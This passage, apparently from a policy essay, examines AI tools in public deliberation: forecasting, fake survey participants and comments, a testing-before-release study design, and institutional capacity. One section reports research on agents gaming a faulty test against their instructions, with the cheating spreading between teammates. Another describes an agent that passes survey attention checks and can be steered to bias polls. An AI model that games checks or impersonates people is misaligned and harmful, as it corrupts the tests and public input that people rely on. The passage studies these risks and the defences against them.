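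*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each agent different evidence also helped prevent herding. An organiser could therefore use models from several makers, give them different documents and collect their answers before they see one another's. The organiser would then have to pay and check several suppliers, and sometimes include a weaker model because it makes different mistakes.

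AI agents that work together can also copy each other's bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted". Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, nearly always marked "rejected", also cheated.

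Models varied widely in how often they cheated, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Every task involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results may not apply to deliberation. Still, agents that divide up thousands of public comments could plausibly learn from each other to skim the long ones. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating; in one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. Starting a fresh agent for each task, with only the previous agent's written notes, also removed most of the carry-over from one problem to the next. But fresh agents repeat work and can't learn as much from their predecessors' good ideas.

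### Participants who are not people

Online deliberations also must check that their participants are real. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks and could follow instructions to bias a poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that such an agent might still not last in a panel that tracks its members' identities and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that found likely AI text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood replied that the company had a financial stake in the result and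 had not let outsiders test its detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their tests for detecting AI agents to people in person, and 2.4 per cent of those people failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been real people who looked up or pasted answers.

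The tests never caught an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance. Running the agent on a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23, so nobody would use it to earn money. But someone who wanted to influence a policy could run 100 false participants for $623.

Faking a person is harder over a weekend of live video than in a survey or other written consultation, where it doesn't always require AI. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, as the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* recounts. A Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology traced the comments to CiviClick, a platform that advertises its use of AI. CiviClick's chief executive said in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that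 this campaign had not used AI. In a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on comments said they had never sent them.

Agencies can telephone a random sample of commenters and use comments as a source of arguments instead of counting them as votes. For a deliberative poll, organisers can post invitations to random home addresses, check identities and hold at least one session in person. These measures are expensive, and identity checks may deter people who distrust the government. The measures also don't stop real participants from having an AI write their answers.

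### A worked example: testing before release

Suppose a legislative committee is considering a bill that would bar companies from releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) until an outside body has tested it. Asking a panel whether release should depend on outside testing would combine three kinds of question that need different processes:

| Kind of question | Example | Process | AI's tasks |
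|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastable | Will outside testers find a serious fault that the developer missed in at least two of the next ten major releases? | Prediction poll | Collect past cases; make separate forecasts |
| Technical | How often do testers find a fault that is known to be there? | Trial with planted faults, then an IDEA panel of experts | Run routine tests; summarise the experts' reasons |
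| Value | How many safe models may testing delay in order to stop a dangerous one? | Deliberative poll | Explain terms; translate; point out missing views |

The forecasters and experts would report first, so that the public could discuss concrete trade-offs. For example, if 10 of every 100 models were dangerous, and testers caught 60 per cent of those but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe ones, testing would stop six dangerous models, miss four and delay nine safe ones. Participants could consider whether that is worthwhile without first settling how well testing works. They should also see how much these numbers change under the experts' highest and lowest estimates.

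Forecasting whether tested models will cause fewer accidents than untested ones could mislead people about the effect of testing, because careful companies may be the most willing to have their models tested. The same selection problem makes prices in decision markets hard to interpret. If the bill passed, the testing body could learn more by choosing at random which models to examine more deeply.

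An advisory committee with members on both sides of the dispute, not an AI, should choose the agenda and approve the briefing. No large AI company is neutral about release rules, so the organisers could have three models summarise the discussions: two from rival companies and one whose weights anyone can download and run. People would then check the points where the summaries differ.

To find out what the AI adds, the organisers could recruit 600 residents who are willing to attend and assign them by lot to three arms:

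- 200 people deliberate in groups of ten with a chatbot and an AI facilitator.
- 200 people get the same briefing, with human moderators and a shared document but no AI.
- 200 people only answer the surveys.

Comparing the first two arms isolates the effect of the AI, and comparing either with the third shows the effect of the whole event. At typical rates for professional facilitators, moderators for the second arm's 20 groups would cost $60,000 to $120,000 for two days.

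The organisers should decide beforehand what would count as failure. Everyone could answer factual questions and work through a problem like the one about the 100 models. If the AI-aided groups came to favour the bill more than the human-led groups did, but did no better on the questions and the problem, the aid may have steered them.

An experiment of this size could miss such steering. If people in the same group end up slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), 200 people per arm would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations. Detecting a slant of 0.17, like that of the chatbot that favoured social media, would take about 800 per arm. The organisers could test for slant with fewer people, about 560 per version, by having people use different versions of the chatbot individually before the event.

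The forecasting poll needs its own comparison of people alone, people using AI and AI alone on the same questions. The organisers could repeat the forecasts and technical tests every six months and the deliberative poll less often. The legislative committee would publish a draft decision before the process began and promise to answer each recommendation within, say, 60 days.

### Can public institutions run such aids?

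In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Weinberg (2026) argues that public institutions are not ready for AI-enabled deliberation. Parliaments and local governments have too few staff who can evaluate AI tools, so they depend on private suppliers and often waive or neglect their audit rights. There is also no established international standard for these tools. In one hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood, and an AI summary folds them into a vague category or drops them. Weinberg wants governments to hire technical staff, fund open-source platforms and reject any tool that preserves rare views less well than human summarisers do.

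The same analysis also includes much of the optimists' case. According to it, tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and could let tens of thousands of people take part, help those who know less about a subject, remove barriers such as language and disability, and show what officials did with the advice. In Fort Collins, Colorado, AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed use of land. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with supporters in several countries, aims to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies. Optimists can also point to institutions that successfully adopted simpler tools, as Taiwan's government did with Join.

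Both sides may overestimate the tools. Alsobay and colleagues' AI facilitator did not improve its groups' choices, and better contracts and more staff would not have changed that. Speed is also a problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* notes that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough. An agency that uses AI to summarise 50,000 comments in two days has already given up oversight at that speed.

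The capacity an institution needs depends largely on the size of the consultation. Forty residents can read a summary of their own discussion and correct it in an afternoon, so a county can use AI in a small assembly without employing an expert in algorithms. With 10,000 comments, staff could check the AI's classification of a random 300, which would take ten hours at two minutes each. If the tool had misclassified 5 per cent, staff could estimate its error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But a view that appears in only 200 of the 10,000 comments would appear about six times in the sample, too few to show whether the tool handles it fairly.

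Weinberg's proposal to show participants how the AI classified their comments would work better for rare views, because the people who wrote the comments are the most likely to notice a mistake. But they would have to check, and HABERMOLT's users rarely corrected what their AI agents had written for them.
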